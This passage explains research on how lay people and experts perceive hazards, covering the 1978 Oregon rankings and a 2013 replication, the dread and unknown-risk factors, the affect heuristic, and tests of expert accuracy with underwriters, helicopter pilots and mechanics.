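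The League's rankings also differed from its death estimates for more ordinary hazards. It estimated that alcohol killed four times as many people as handguns, but ranked handguns third and alcohol sixth. It also estimated that swimming killed nearly twice as many people as private flying, but ranked private flying twelve places higher. Better statistics would not have removed either mismatch, since the League had correctly estimated which hazard in each pair killed more people.

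For some hazards, though, such as smoking and X-rays, part of the gap between lay risk ratings and deaths does come from mistaken beliefs about deaths. Across the eleven deadliest hazards, the League's risk ranking has a correlation of about 0.68 with the technical estimates of deaths and about 0.84 with the League's own estimates. A League member who learned that X-rays killed 2,300 people and not 90 might well have ranked them higher. Nuclear power needs another explanation. Ratings of dread, of how likely a mishap is to kill, and of deaths in a disastrous year, combined with the ordinary fatality estimates, closely predicted the League's and students' risk ratings, with a multiple correlation of 0.95.

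### The same list 35 years later

In August 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber asked a new set of Americans to judge the same 30 hazards, which lets us check whether perceived risk had changed along with the hazards. They recruited 83 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and dropped eight who had clearly not read the instructions. They assigned 42 of the other 75 to judge benefits and 33 to judge risks.

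The rankings hardly changed between 1978 and 2013. The risk rankings correlate at 0.83, about as strongly as the League's and the students' rankings did in the 1970s, and the benefit rankings correlate at 0.91.

| Hazard | League rank, 1970s | Average rating, 2013 | Rank, 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | 1 | 64 | 2 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 50 | 6 |
| Handguns | 3 | 77 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 56 | 3 (tie) |
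| Spray cans | 14 | 23 | 21 |
| Commercial aviation | 17 | 34 | 15 |
| X-rays | 22 | 20 | 23 (tie) |
| Railroads | 24 | 35 | 14 |
| Vaccinations | 30 | 20 | 23 (tie) |

Many of the hazards had changed in the meantime. The share of Americans who smoked fell from 34% in 1978 to 19% in 2011. Firearm deaths fell from a peak of 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011. Fatal aviation accidents declined steadily even though airlines carried far more passengers. Vaccines became safer and more effective.

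A ranking changes only when the relative positions of its items change, so the stable order doesn't prove that lay judgments ignore changes in the world. Deaths from smoking and guns could fall by a third or half and both would still be among the deadliest items on the list, so a perfectly informed public would have kept them near the top. The rating scale has the same limitation, because everyone gives the least risky item a 10. If all 30 hazards became half as deadly, an accurate rater would give the same ratings as before.

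Individual items are more informative, and they don't follow a single pattern. Commercial aviation moved up two places in the lay risk ranking even though it had become much safer. Vaccinations rose from last place to a tie with X-rays, bicycles and antibiotics. Fox-Glassman and Weber write that loud voices were still questioning vaccines at the time, despite an overwhelming scientific consensus. Spray cans dropped seven places, possibly because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chlorofluorocarbons in them. But those chemicals endangered the ozone layer more than the person holding the can, so even this drop doesn't correspond closely to a change in deaths.

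The 2013 participants also judged the present level of risk acceptable in two thirds of cases, compared with 40% for the League in 1978, and the share of judgments that something should be safer fell from a half to about a quarter. Fox-Glassman and Weber think that real improvements in safety are perhaps the more likely explanation. That may be right, but the original researchers described their participants as "a generally liberal, environmentally minded group", and such people may always have wanted stricter standards than other Americans.

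The sizes of the 2013 ratings match deaths no better than those of the earlier ratings did. Participants rated handguns 1.4 times as risky as smoking. All firearms, including rifles and shotguns, killed about 32,000 people a year (10.4 per 100,000), while the US Surgeon General's report of 2014 attributed more than 480,000 deaths a year to smoking, about fifteen times as many. Participants also rated smoking only 1.5 times as risky as private flying. In the technical estimates of the 1970s, smoking caused over 100 times as many deaths as private flying, and the ratio has not come anywhere near 1.5 since.

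Lay people had not moved closer to the experts either. The 2013 lay ratings have a correlation of only about 0.33 with the experts' ranking from the 1970s, compared with 0.59 for the League's ratings. The largest disagreements were over mountain climbing, nuclear power, contraceptives and X-rays. An expert panel in 2013 might have ranked some items differently, so the low correlation may partly reflect the age of the expert list.

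### How far the results reach

None of the groups was a sample of the American public. The League members, students and Active Club members were volunteers from one Oregon university town. *Images of disaster*, an article about opposition to nuclear power, used surveys at the University of Oregon and of the Eugene League but none of the general public, so most of its data has the same limitation. People who join a civic organisation to study public issues probably know more about hazards than most people do, and may also have firmer opinions about them.

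The 2013 participants came from all over the country, but more than half were Democrats, compared with 31% of Americans at the time. Each earned $3 for a task that took about 90 minutes. Some of their answers look implausible. When asked how much safer each activity would have to become before its risk was acceptable, the 33 people who had rated risks answered, on average, 12.1 times for skiing and 1.1 times for handguns, which they had just rated the riskiest item on the list. Either some participants lost patience with the question or something went wrong in the analysis. The risk ranking looks sounder because it came from a simpler task at the start of the session and is consistent with earlier work, but it is based on only 33 people's answers.

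The list also mixes jobs, sports, consumer products, surgery and whole industries. How finely a list divides its items can change people's answers. Slovic and colleagues report that people judged the same set of car faults to cause about 30% more breakdowns when researchers presented the faults as two categories instead of one. The list of 30 hazards divides road traffic into motor vehicles, motorcycles and bicycles, but groups mining, air pollution and electrocution under electric power. Nobody knows how the ranks would change if the list split up electric power and combined the vehicles.

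Some analysts in the 1970s compared such different hazards on one scale. Cohen and Lee, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, ranked hazards by how much they shorten the average life and said that society's priorities should follow roughly the same order. Slovic and colleagues reply that a comparison of hazards doesn't by itself imply any decision. One could calculate, for example, that an hour on a motorcycle is as risky as an hour of being 75 years old, or that each take-off or landing in an airliner shortens the average passenger's life by 15 minutes. The first comparison gives no guidance on what to do about motorcycles or old age. The 15 minutes in the second is only an average, since nearly all passengers lose nothing and a few lose decades.

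The correlations with deaths use group averages, which hide a great deal of disagreement among individuals. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, measures how closely the members of a group agree in their rankings, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For the risk ratings, W was 0.50 in 1978 and 0.37 in 2013. In a group of m people, the average rank correlation between two members is (mW − 1) / (m − 1). For the 33 people in 2013, this is (33 × 0.37 − 1) / 32, or about 0.35.

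The ratings of two people in the 2013 study would typically have correlated at about 0.35, while the average ratings of all 33 correlated at 0.83 with the 1978 averages. Averaging cancels out individual raters' quirks and keeps what they have in common. The League's correlation of 0.62 with the technical estimates is also based on its members' average ratings, so most individual members would probably have had lower correlations.

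## What dread and unknown risk measure

In *Rating the Risks*, lay people gave higher risk ratings to hazards they dreaded, even when they expected few deaths from them in a normal year. The dread ratings belong to the psychometric paradigm, a method in which people rate many hazards on numerical scales and researchers analyse the pattern of the ratings. Its best-known results are two factors, dread risk and unknown risk. Whether these factors carry any information about the harm a hazard does depends partly on how researchers derive them from the ratings.

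### From nine scales to two factors

Besides judging risk, the League members, students, Active Club members and experts rated all 30 hazards on nine seven-point scales. Eight of these covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, whether those exposed can control it, whether it is new or familiar, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. The ninth scale, dread, ran from risks that people can think about reasonably calmly to risks that they dread "on the level of a gut reaction".

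The researchers then averaged each group's answers to get one number for each hazard on each scale, or 270 numbers per group. They correlated every pair of scales across the 30 hazards, for a total of 36 correlations. Many scales overlapped. For example, hazards that people rated as voluntary were usually also rated as controllable and well understood. With this much overlap, two or three underlying dimensions might describe the hazards nearly as well as the nine scales.

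Researchers use factor analysis to find such dimensions. In the version that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein used, a computer forms a weighted sum of the nine scales, called a factor, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation among the hazards as possible. It then forms a second factor, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. If two factors account for most of the variation, the researchers can plot each hazard as a point on a flat map with little loss of information. Finally, they rotate the axes until each scale lines up as closely as possible with one axis and as little as possible with the other. Rotation doesn't change the distances between hazards, but it makes the axes easier to name.

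A scale's loading on a factor is the correlation between the two. When the factors are uncorrelated, the squared loading is the share of the scale's variation that the factor accounts for. *Integrating Sociological and Psychological Approaches to Public Perceptions of Environmental Risks* (Marris, Langford and O'Riordan, 1996) reports a survey of 131 residents of Norwich, England, who rated 13 risks on nine similar scales. A related method of analysis gave three factors. Dread had loadings of 0.53, 0.60 and −0.60 on them, and the squares, 0.28, 0.36 and 0.36, add up to 1. The three factors together therefore accounted for essentially all the variation in the average dread ratings, but no single factor accounted for more than 36% of it. Thirteen risks are very few for nine scales, and Marris and colleagues advise caution about the result. It is still a reminder that researchers choose the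 names of factors, and that a factor named after one scale may consist mostly of others.

The Oregon data yielded two factors that looked the same for all four groups. People rated nuclear power at or near the undesirable end of every scale, judging its risks involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. They rated X-rays as more voluntary, more familiar and less dreaded.

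The experts and the lay groups gave quite similar average ratings on the nine scales, so both described nuclear power as a dreaded and potentially catastrophic technology. But the experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. Much of the disagreement described in the previous section was therefore about whether these characteristics should count as risk.

### Eighteen scales and 81 hazards

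Later studies used longer lists of hazards. In one, 175 people rated 90 hazards, from hair dyes to nuclear power stations, on 18 scales. The new scales included whether a risk threatens future generations, whether the people who bear it also get the benefits, and whether it is growing. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports that the same two factors kept appearing for lay people and experts and for large and varied lists of hazards. Several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

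Another study split broad hazards into narrower ones, dividing smoking into disease and fires, and nuclear power into reactor accidents, uranium mining and radioactive waste. The factors changed little. The resulting map of 81 hazards became well known after Slovic published it in *Science* in 1987.

The horizontal axis of the map is dread risk. People rated hazards on the right as uncontrollable, dreaded, catastrophic, fatal, unfairly distributed, dangerous to future generations, hard to reduce, increasing and involuntary. The vertical axis is unknown risk. They rated hazards near the top as new, delayed in their effects, hard to observe, and poorly understood by scientists and the people exposed. Nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology are at the top right. Microwave ovens and antibiotics are at the top left, because people thought their risks were poorly understood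 but did not dread them. Nerve gas and dams are at the bottom right, and bicycles and power mowers are at the bottom left.

Dread and unknown risk come from analyzing people's ratings of hazards, and other methods give different results. When Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people how similar pairs of hazards were, people judged homicide to be like war and terrorism, although its ratings were very different from theirs. In another study of this kind, people judged nuclear power and ordinary electric power to be quite similar, perhaps because both produce electricity. Slovic and colleagues conclude that people have no single mental map of hazards.

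The scales can also prompt concerns that people wouldn't raise on their own. When Timothy Earle and Michael Lindell asked open-ended questions about hazardous industrial plants, nobody mentioned future generations. In studies that ask about future generations, people express concern about them, and their answers are among the best predictors of their risk ratings. People may already care about their descendants but not think of them in this context, or the question may create the concern. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is correct.

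### What each factor predicts

Dread risk is a much better predictor than unknown risk of how risky people think a hazard is. The higher a hazard scores on dread risk, the riskier people think it is, and the more they want its risk reduced and strictly regulated. For the original 30 hazards, the average risk ratings of 95 lay people correlated at 0.71 with how likely a mishap was to be fatal, 0.68 with dread, and 0.81 with the wish to see the risk reduced. The correlations were only 0.30 with catastrophic potential and 0.24 with each of the two scales about knowledge. Voluntariness, which Starr had thought was the key to what risks people accept, had almost no correlation with the risk ratings (−0.05).

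Each of these correlations covers one characteristic, but many of the characteristics overlap. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed the average ratings of 84 of the 90 hazards with multiple regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. They left out the other six, such as terrorism and warfare, which were outside the usual concerns of risk managers. Five of the six predictors in their final model are shown here. The sixth was how soon the harm occurs.

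| Average rating of the hazard | Effect on dread | Effect on perceived risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat to future generations | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Expected deaths in an average year | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.21 | −0.10 |
| Personal pleasure | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Economic benefit | −0.28 | −0.14 |

A value of 0.37 means that a hazard one standard deviation higher in expected deaths has an average risk rating 0.37 standard deviations higher, if the other characteristics stay the same. The six predictors explain 74% of the variation across hazards in dread and 81% in perceived risk.

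In the table, perceived risk rises with the number of deaths people expect but dread hardly does, although researchers often treat the two as the same. Gregory and Mendelsohn infer that making a technology statistically safer may do little to reduce people's dread of it.

That inference is less secure than it sounds, because their result depends on the scale. A few hazards with enormous death tolls dominate a linear measure of deaths. When Gregory and Mendelsohn sorted the hazards into only three classes of expected deaths, the effect on dread rose to 0.23, which was statistically significant, and the effect on perceived risk rose to 0.62. Dread is then connected with expected deaths after all, but much more weakly than perceived risk is. (The figures for deaths are the participants' own estimates, so they don't show how dread relates to the actual death toll.)

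Unknown risk matters more than dread risk for how people react to an accident. Slovic and colleagues took 30 hazards from all parts of the map and asked 78 students how strongly an accident that killed one or two people would signal that similar or worse accidents might follow. This rating, called signal value, correlated at 0.58 with dread risk and at 0.71 with unknown risk. Because the two factors are nearly uncorrelated, their joint correlation with signal value is about the square root of 0.58² + 0.71², or 0.92, which is the value the researchers found. Signal value correlated at 0.94 with how serious the students thought the accident was.

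In an earlier study, 21 women judged ten imaginary accidents, including a bus that skidded on ice and killed 27 people and a partial reactor meltdown that killed one. They thought the accidents with more deaths caused more grief. But the number of deaths had no relation to how hard they wanted society to work to prevent a repetition, which depended on how much the accident revealed about the hazard.

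### Averages and individuals

All the high correlations so far are between averages. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued in a series of papers that the original model explains only about a fifth of the differences in perceived risk between individuals, and that this is too little for a theory of how people perceive risk.

Slovic and colleagues tested whether, among the 95 lay people, those who dreaded a given hazard more also thought it riskier. The correlation between dread and perceived risk across individuals, averaged over the 30 hazards, was 0.19, compared with 0.68 between the hazards' average ratings. For the likelihood of death, the correlation was 0.26 across individuals and 0.71 between the averages, and for the wish to reduce the risk it was 0.43 and 0.81. They called these results "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals.

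The Norwich survey gave similar results. Marris and colleagues used all nine scales together to predict how individual residents rated each risk. The table gives the share of the variation between people that the scales explained for eight of the 13 risks, first in ratings of how risky each one is and then in ratings of how unacceptable its present risk is.

| Risk | Riskiness | Unacceptability |
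| --- | --- | --- |
| Food colourings | 41% | 29% |
| Nuclear power | 34% | 42% |
| Genetic engineering | 32% | 36% |
| Microwave ovens | 27% | 35% |
| Ozone depletion | 21% | 50% |
| AIDS | 15% | 27% |
| Alcoholic drinks | 14% | 25% |
| War | 6% | 13% |

Over all 13 risks, the median is 25% for riskiness and 29% for unacceptability. A German study of 408 people by Schütz and colleagues, which Marris and colleagues cite, found between 21% and 57% for 30 risks. These shares aren't negligible, but they are much lower than the 81% that Gregory and Mendelsohn obtained with averages. People's general views about society, the main rival explanation, accounted for less, at most 14% in Norwich.

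Some correlations between average ratings disappeared when Marris and colleagues compared individuals' answers about each risk separately. On average, the less the residents thought a risk was understood by those exposed to it, the fewer people they thought it injured, with a correlation of −0.91. Individuals' answers showed no such relationship for any of the 13 risks. In discussion groups, some people said that they didn't worry about what they didn't know, that ignorance took away their control, and that companies and governments were hiding the facts. The same people often held all three views, so part of the problem was that one number on a scale could not represent their opinion.

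Treating a relationship between averages as if it held for individuals is an ecological fallacy. Marris and colleagues think some early interpretations of the psychometric studies may contain this mistake.

A simple model shows why the two sets of results can both be right. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a hazard part, which is the same for everyone and has a variance of 1, and a personal part, such as a mood or a dislike of extreme numbers, which has a variance of 3. Suppose also that a person's dread rating and risk rating have only the hazard part in common. Pooling all the individual ratings then gives a correlation between dread and risk of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. Averaging each hazard's ratings over 95 people reduces the personal variance to 3/95, or about 0.03, and raises the correlation to 1/1.03, or 0.97. Among people rating the same hazard, the hazard part is constant, so the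 correlation is 0.

Comparing the average ratings of different hazards is a good way to find out why the public worries more about reactors than about X-rays. Averages are a poor way to find out why one person fears reactors and a neighbour doesn't.

Slovic and colleagues also argue that the low individual correlations understate the connection. Careless answers and different ways of using the scale weaken every correlation between individuals. And if everyone gives nuclear power the highest score for dread, dread can't correlate with anything, however much it influences people. In 1982, Gardner and colleagues avoided this last problem by recruiting 367 people with very different opinions, including members of the Sierra Club (an environmental organisation), nuclear engineers and car-wash attendants. They found many of the same relationships between individuals' ratings of nuclear power that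 others had found by comparing hazards.

That is a good argument for using the two factors to describe hazards. But they don't fully explain anyone's opinion, since in most of the Norwich cases more than two thirds of the differences between people remained unexplained.

### Liking a technology and fearing it

In the regression above, people also gave lower risk ratings to hazards they enjoyed or thought economically useful. Personal pleasure had a much larger effect for technologies than for consumer products and activities. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggest that a risk rating is a net rating, from which people have already subtracted some of the benefit.

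In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Slovic found that this inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was linked to how good or bad people judged an activity to be overall. The pattern is odd because there is no reason for actual risk and benefit to be inversely related. If anything, they should rise together among technologies in use, because people tend to abandon things that are both dangerous and useless. Starr's accident data, whatever their faults, were supposed to show such a rise.

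One explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of a technology from their general feeling about it. A good feeling produces a high benefit rating and a low risk rating. If this is right, people with less time to think should rely more on the feeling, and the inverse relation between the two ratings should get stronger. Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson found that it did get stronger under time pressure in experiments published in 2000.

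In one experiment, people read about only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Many who read about the benefits then changed their opinion of the risks, and vice versa. For example, people who read that a technology's benefits were high tended to see it as safer than they had before.

The time-pressure result is harder to explain without appealing to feelings. The other result may have a rational explanation, since someone who learns that a technology is very useful may reasonably suppose that engineers have worked on it for a long time and made it safer. The participants could also have been giving the net ratings that Gregory and Mendelsohn describe.

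People also differ in how they relate risk to benefit. Slovic and colleagues describe work by Tiemann and Tiemann (1983), who found a polarised group that thought beneficial activities safe and the rest risky, as the affect heuristic would predict. Another group saw trade-offs and thought some activities both very beneficial and very risky. This may be why Slovic and colleagues found little systematic relation between average risk and benefit ratings across all hazards.

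Slovic and colleagues report that people who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s thought its risks were unacceptable and its benefits low, and that many saw it as a mere supplement to other sources of energy. Part of a high risk rating may therefore reflect a belief that a technology has little use. That belief may be a good reason to oppose the technology, but it isn't evidence of how many people the technology will kill.

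### Do the factors carry information about harm?

Some of the scales concern facts that others can check, though raters may get them wrong. Dams can kill more people at once than bicycles can, asbestos takes decades to cause cancer, and a technology's age is a matter of record. The dread scale, however, records a rater's reaction, so nobody can check whether a rating of 5 is correct.

Factor analysis combines ratings of dread and catastrophic potential in one score. The Norwich residents gave mugging and ozone depletion almost the same average dread, 3.3 and 3.2 on a five-point scale, but rated their catastrophic potential 1.9 and 4.4. Two hazards could therefore get similar scores on a dread factor, one because it frightens people and the other because it could harm millions. The catastrophe ratings alone would be better evidence of disaster potential.

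Most hazards have little disaster potential. *Rating the Risks* concludes that disaster potential explains much or all of the gap between the perceived risk of nuclear power and its ordinary death toll, but only partly explains the ratings of the other hazards on the list.

Another way to approach the question is to look at what happened to the hazards on the 81-item map. The ratings date from around 1980, so there are more than four decades of later evidence. The seven items below are a chosen sample that shows the range of outcomes, and a different choice could make the map look better or worse. (PCBs, or polychlorinated biphenyls, are oily chemicals once common in electrical equipment.)

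| Hazard | Position on the map | Later record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microwave ovens | Low dread, very unknown | The US Food and Drug Administration caps leakage far below the level known to harm people |
| Saccharin | Low dread, very unknown | The US National Toxicology Program removed it from its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000 |
| DNA technology | High dread, very unknown | The US National Academies found in 2016 no evidence that genetically engineered crops were riskier to eat than others |
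| Asbestos insulation | Above average on dread, somewhat unknown | The World Health Organization attributes over 200,000 deaths a year to exposure at work |
| PCBs | Above average on dread, somewhat unknown | The International Agency for Research on Cancer classed them as a cause of human cancer in 2013 |
| Lead in petrol | Near the middle | The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents over 1.2 million early deaths a year |
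| Large dams | High dread, well known | Two dams above Derna, Libya, collapsed in 2023 and killed thousands |

In this sample, a high rating on unknown risk was not associated with later harm. Microwave ovens, saccharin and DNA technology all rated near the top, and none has turned out to kill many people. This is what one would expect if people were right that the risks were poorly understood, because a poorly understood hazard can prove either more or less dangerous than it first seemed. A high rating is therefore better evidence that estimates of a risk will change than that they will rise.

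Dread matches actual harm somewhat better. Asbestos, PCBs and large dams were on the high-dread side and have done serious harm, while microwave ovens and saccharin were on the low-dread side and have not. But the raters could have learned about most of this harm from the news. American regulators had been restricting asbestos since the early 1970s, and Congress had voted in 1976 to end the manufacture of PCBs. The ratings of these two probably reflected what scientists had already announced, so they are weak evidence that dread can predict harm.

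The Food and Drug Administration proposed banning saccharin in 1977 after it caused tumours in rats. People apparently knew of the possible danger but rightly did not dread it.

Lead in petrol is the worst failure in the table. Its dangers were known by the 1970s, when the US government began to reduce the amount of lead in petrol. But lead does its damage slowly, through heart disease in adults and impaired learning in children, and doctors can almost never attribute one person's death to car exhaust. It has few of the characteristics of hazards at the dreaded end of the map, which are catastrophic and visibly fatal. A harm spread thinly over hundreds of millions of people can be enormous in total and still get an unremarkable dread rating.

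DNA technology is the only one of the seven that had almost no track record when people rated it. So far, their dread has not proved justified for food or for medicines such as insulin made by engineered bacteria. But it is too early to call the fear entirely unfounded, because the item also covers work on microbes, and governments still restrict some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous.

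## Tests of whether experts judge risk more accurately

*Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public. It found little evidence that experts judge risk more accurately, or even differently. By the end of the 1990s, most researchers had accepted that experts were more accurate.

The experts in the nine studies included toxicologists, nuclear scientists and computer scientists, and most of them rated risks lower than lay people did. But managers in charge of preventing losses in North Sea oil and gas production gave ratings similar to the public's, and undergraduates' ratings of the political riskiness of countries were close to those of professional analysts.

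Eight of the nine studies did not test whether the lower ratings were more accurate. The exception was the Oregon study, in which 15 risk assessors' ratings followed yearly deaths more closely than lay ratings did. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, object that the lay groups were not told that their ratings would be judged against death tolls. They also doubt that 15 people could have had real expertise in hazards ranging from mountain climbing to spray cans. The assessors may simply have seen more tables of yearly deaths, which are useful but don't help in judging a hazard that no table covers.

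### Sex, race and education

Rowe and Wright also complained that the experts and lay people in these studies differed in more than expertise. Such differences were large in a Dutch survey about the millennium bug, the feared failure of computers at the start of the year 2000. According to Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, men made up 93% of the computer experts but 63% of the lay people. The experts were also ten years younger on average, and 88% were highly educated, compared with 41% of the lay people.

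This matters because some of the same characteristics go with lower risk ratings among laypeople. Men tend to judge risks lower than women do, and white people lower than people of colour (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000, *Gender, race, and perceived risk*). An earlier American survey had traced these differences mainly to about 30% of white men. White men stood apart again in the 2000 paper's survey, but the pattern was more complicated. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, attribute the pattern to group loyalty, which makes people doubt evidence of a danger when accepting it would threaten their group's standing.

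If men rated a hazard at 50 out of 100 and women rated it at 60, regardless of expertise, a group with the Dutch experts' share of men would average 50.7, and one with the lay people's share would average 53.7. Expertise would seem to lower the rating by three points even though it had no effect.

But the three points are only 30% of the difference between the sexes, so a mismatch like this can't explain a very large gap. In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues compared 150 Canadian toxicologists, 77% of them men, with 1,506 members of the Canadian public. For 36 of the 38 hazards, the public was more likely than the toxicologists to answer "high risk", often by a wide margin. The different share of men could hardly produce that alone, though differences in age, education and political outlook might add to its effect.

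It is unclear whether the difference between men and women holds among experts. The women toxicologists in that survey gave moderate or high ratings more often than the men, especially for asbestos and breast implants. In *Expert vs. public perception of population health risks in Canada*, Krewski, Turner and colleagues (2012) found that experts' ratings varied with their professional affiliation but not with their sex.

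### Life underwriters against students

The obvious way to answer Rowe and Wright was to test the accuracy of people who judge the risk of death for a living. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, chose life underwriters, who assess applicants for life insurance. The psychologist James Shanteau had suggested testing insurance analysts in 1978, in a comment on the original experiment about causes of death.

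Wright and colleagues compared the underwriters with university students. They avoided the word "risk" and asked about two frequencies, the chance that a person dies of a given condition and the chance that someone who already has the condition dies of it. The chief underwriter said the second question captured the essence of the daily work. Participants estimated both chances directly and also compared the conditions in pairs.

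The underwriters did only slightly better on some of these measures. Both groups put the causes of death in roughly the right order. Both also gave direct estimates that were too high, and the students' estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. In the pairs, the underwriters were slightly better at picking the deadlier condition, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were significantly better at estimating how many times deadlier it was, though both groups underestimated the ratios, as the Oregon students had done in the 1970s.

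Training may explain why years of practice had helped so little. Wright and colleagues report that insurers assess junior underwriters by how closely their judgments match those of their seniors. If the seniors are wrong, the juniors learn the same errors. Feedback from actual outcomes is rare and late, since an underwriter who accepts a bad risk may not find out until the customer dies, perhaps 20 years into a 25-year policy.

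Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, treat this experiment as close to the best case for experts. The researchers who ran it had designed the questions to resemble the underwriters' work, and the underwriters regularly saw the kind of data that contained the answers. If the underwriters beat students only narrowly under those conditions, there is little reason to expect experts to have a large advantage where there are no data.

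### Helicopter pilots against trainees

Thomson and colleagues dealt with the problem of mismatched groups by comparing 36 experienced Turkish helicopter pilots with 28 trainees, all men who had attended the same military academy and army aviation school. The pilots had flown 2,412 hours on average and the trainees 55. Because experienced pilots tend to be older, the researchers looked for pilots aged 40 or under, but the groups still differed in age by about eleven years.

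Everyone rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings with how often each kind had occurred. Here are seven of the 13:

| Incident | Share of recorded incidents | Pilots' average rating | Trainees' average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hitting a wire, water or the ground in very low flight | 11.1% | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| Power drop | 11.1% | 58.5 | 59.7 |
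| Breakage of the tail rotor shaft | 3.7% | 81.3 | 74.8 |
| Main rotor blade failure | 2.5% | 60.4 | 76.9 |
| Lightning strike | 0% | 48.5 | 68.9 |
| Bird strike | 0% | 30.3 | 46.3 |
| Electrical failure | 0% | 29.6 | 49.8 |

The researchers calculated the correlation between each person's 13 ratings and the 13 true frequencies. The average was 0.29 for the pilots and −0.04 for the trainees. This difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the pilots' correlation was still weak.

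Their advantage also came mostly from one place. Three kinds of incident had never occurred in the records, and the pilots rated all three much lower than the trainees did. Over the other ten kinds, neither group's average ratings rose with frequency. The correlation was about −0.23 for the pilots and −0.33 for the trainees. The pilots knew what hardly ever happens, but their ratings contained little information about which of the remaining incidents were common. (The record is also short. The published percentages fit a total of 81 incidents, so the difference between 2.5% and 3.7% is a single incident.)

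The pilots may have known more about frequencies than their ratings show, because they do not seem to have meant frequency by "risk". A rare failure, such as a broken tail rotor shaft, can still be dangerous, and among equally common incidents the pilots gave higher ratings to those they thought more likely to injure or kill somebody (average partial correlation 0.43).

Thomson and colleagues asked everyone to choose between a safe and a risky action in five imaginary situations. In one, participants had to decide whether to make a very low pass to greet some young people waving from a holiday resort. People with more flying hours chose the risky action more often, with a correlation of 0.42. The researchers think the pilots may have become overconfident because they fly so well.

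The trainees had already taken courses on flight safety, so they weren't lay people either. Thomson and colleagues suggest that the courses may have misled them, because instructors discuss rare and common causes of accidents about equally.

### When experience makes someone accurate

In 1994, Fergus Bolger and George Wright reviewed studies of expert judgment in many fields. Experts performed well in six of the studies and badly in nine. Bolger and Wright attributed the difference to two conditions, ecological validity and learnability. A task has ecological validity if it resembles the expert's usual work and asks for answers in a familiar form. It is learnable if the expert has good data or models and gets usable feedback on earlier judgments. They expected experts to do well only when both conditions hold.

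Weather forecasting is the standard example of a job that meets both. Forecasters in the US National Weather Service give probabilities every day and soon find out whether it rained. For some kinds of weather, their forecasts were more accurate than the statistical methods available in the 1980s. They were also well calibrated, meaning that when they gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time.

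Feedback only helps people who pay attention to it. Willem Wagenaar and Gideon Keren found that blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week but have no reason to keep count, judged how often certain hands occur no better than anyone else.

Feedback can also mislead. In an example from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, a busy waiter decides that some customers look like poor tippers, serves them badly, gets no tip and takes this as proof that he was right. People who manage hazards can have a similar problem, since an inspector who closes a plant that looks dangerous will never learn whether it would have exploded.

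Helicopter accidents are too rare to provide the daily feedback that forecasters get. After each accident in the Turkish army, a committee of officers, test pilots and technicians goes to the site and writes a report that divides the blame, for example 15% to the pilot, 70% to equipment and 15% to maintenance. Every unit receives the report and the pilots discuss it. Thomson and colleagues argue that this can partly make up for the small number of accidents, because the chance that a hydraulic system fails changes little over the years, so lessons from old accidents still apply.

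A new technology rarely offers any of this, and its design may change before anyone has learned from its first accidents. Wright and colleagues say that experts may get no feedback at all for major nuclear accidents. Specialists still know far more than lay people about how the technology works, but nobody can check how well they turn that knowledge into a probability.

Rae and Alexander argue that experts' judgments deserve special weight on questions about well-understood, local causes and effects, such as how a fire spreads or whether a beam will hold. Experts can answer these questions from physical laws, even in new cases. Their judgments have less support when nobody is sure which causes to include in the model. Rae and Alexander contrast predicting how much a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will warm the planet with predicting how governments will respond.

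A large forecasting competition found people who were unusually good at predicting events, mostly political ones. They may have a general skill that would carry over to judging new hazards, or they may just have known a lot about politics, and the results could not show which. The competitors also learned afterwards what had happened, which assessors of a new technology usually can't do.

### Confidence when information is missing

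An experiment with car mechanics suggests that experts without feedback also find it hard to know how uncertain they are. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car won't start, with six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated what share of failed starts each branch caused. Other groups saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, so they should have given a much larger share to "all other problems".

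| Group | Share for "other" on the full tree | Correct share on the pruned tree | Share given on the pruned tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lay people | 8% | 47% | 14% |
| Mechanics | 6% | 44% | 22% |

People who saw the pruned tree should have given "other" the share that people who saw the full tree gave to the missing branches and "other" together. The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, gave it only half that share. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people to the missing branches. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics made about two fifths of the necessary adjustment and the lay people about a sixth. The exact size of the mechanics' advantage is uncertain, because only 13 of them saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one.

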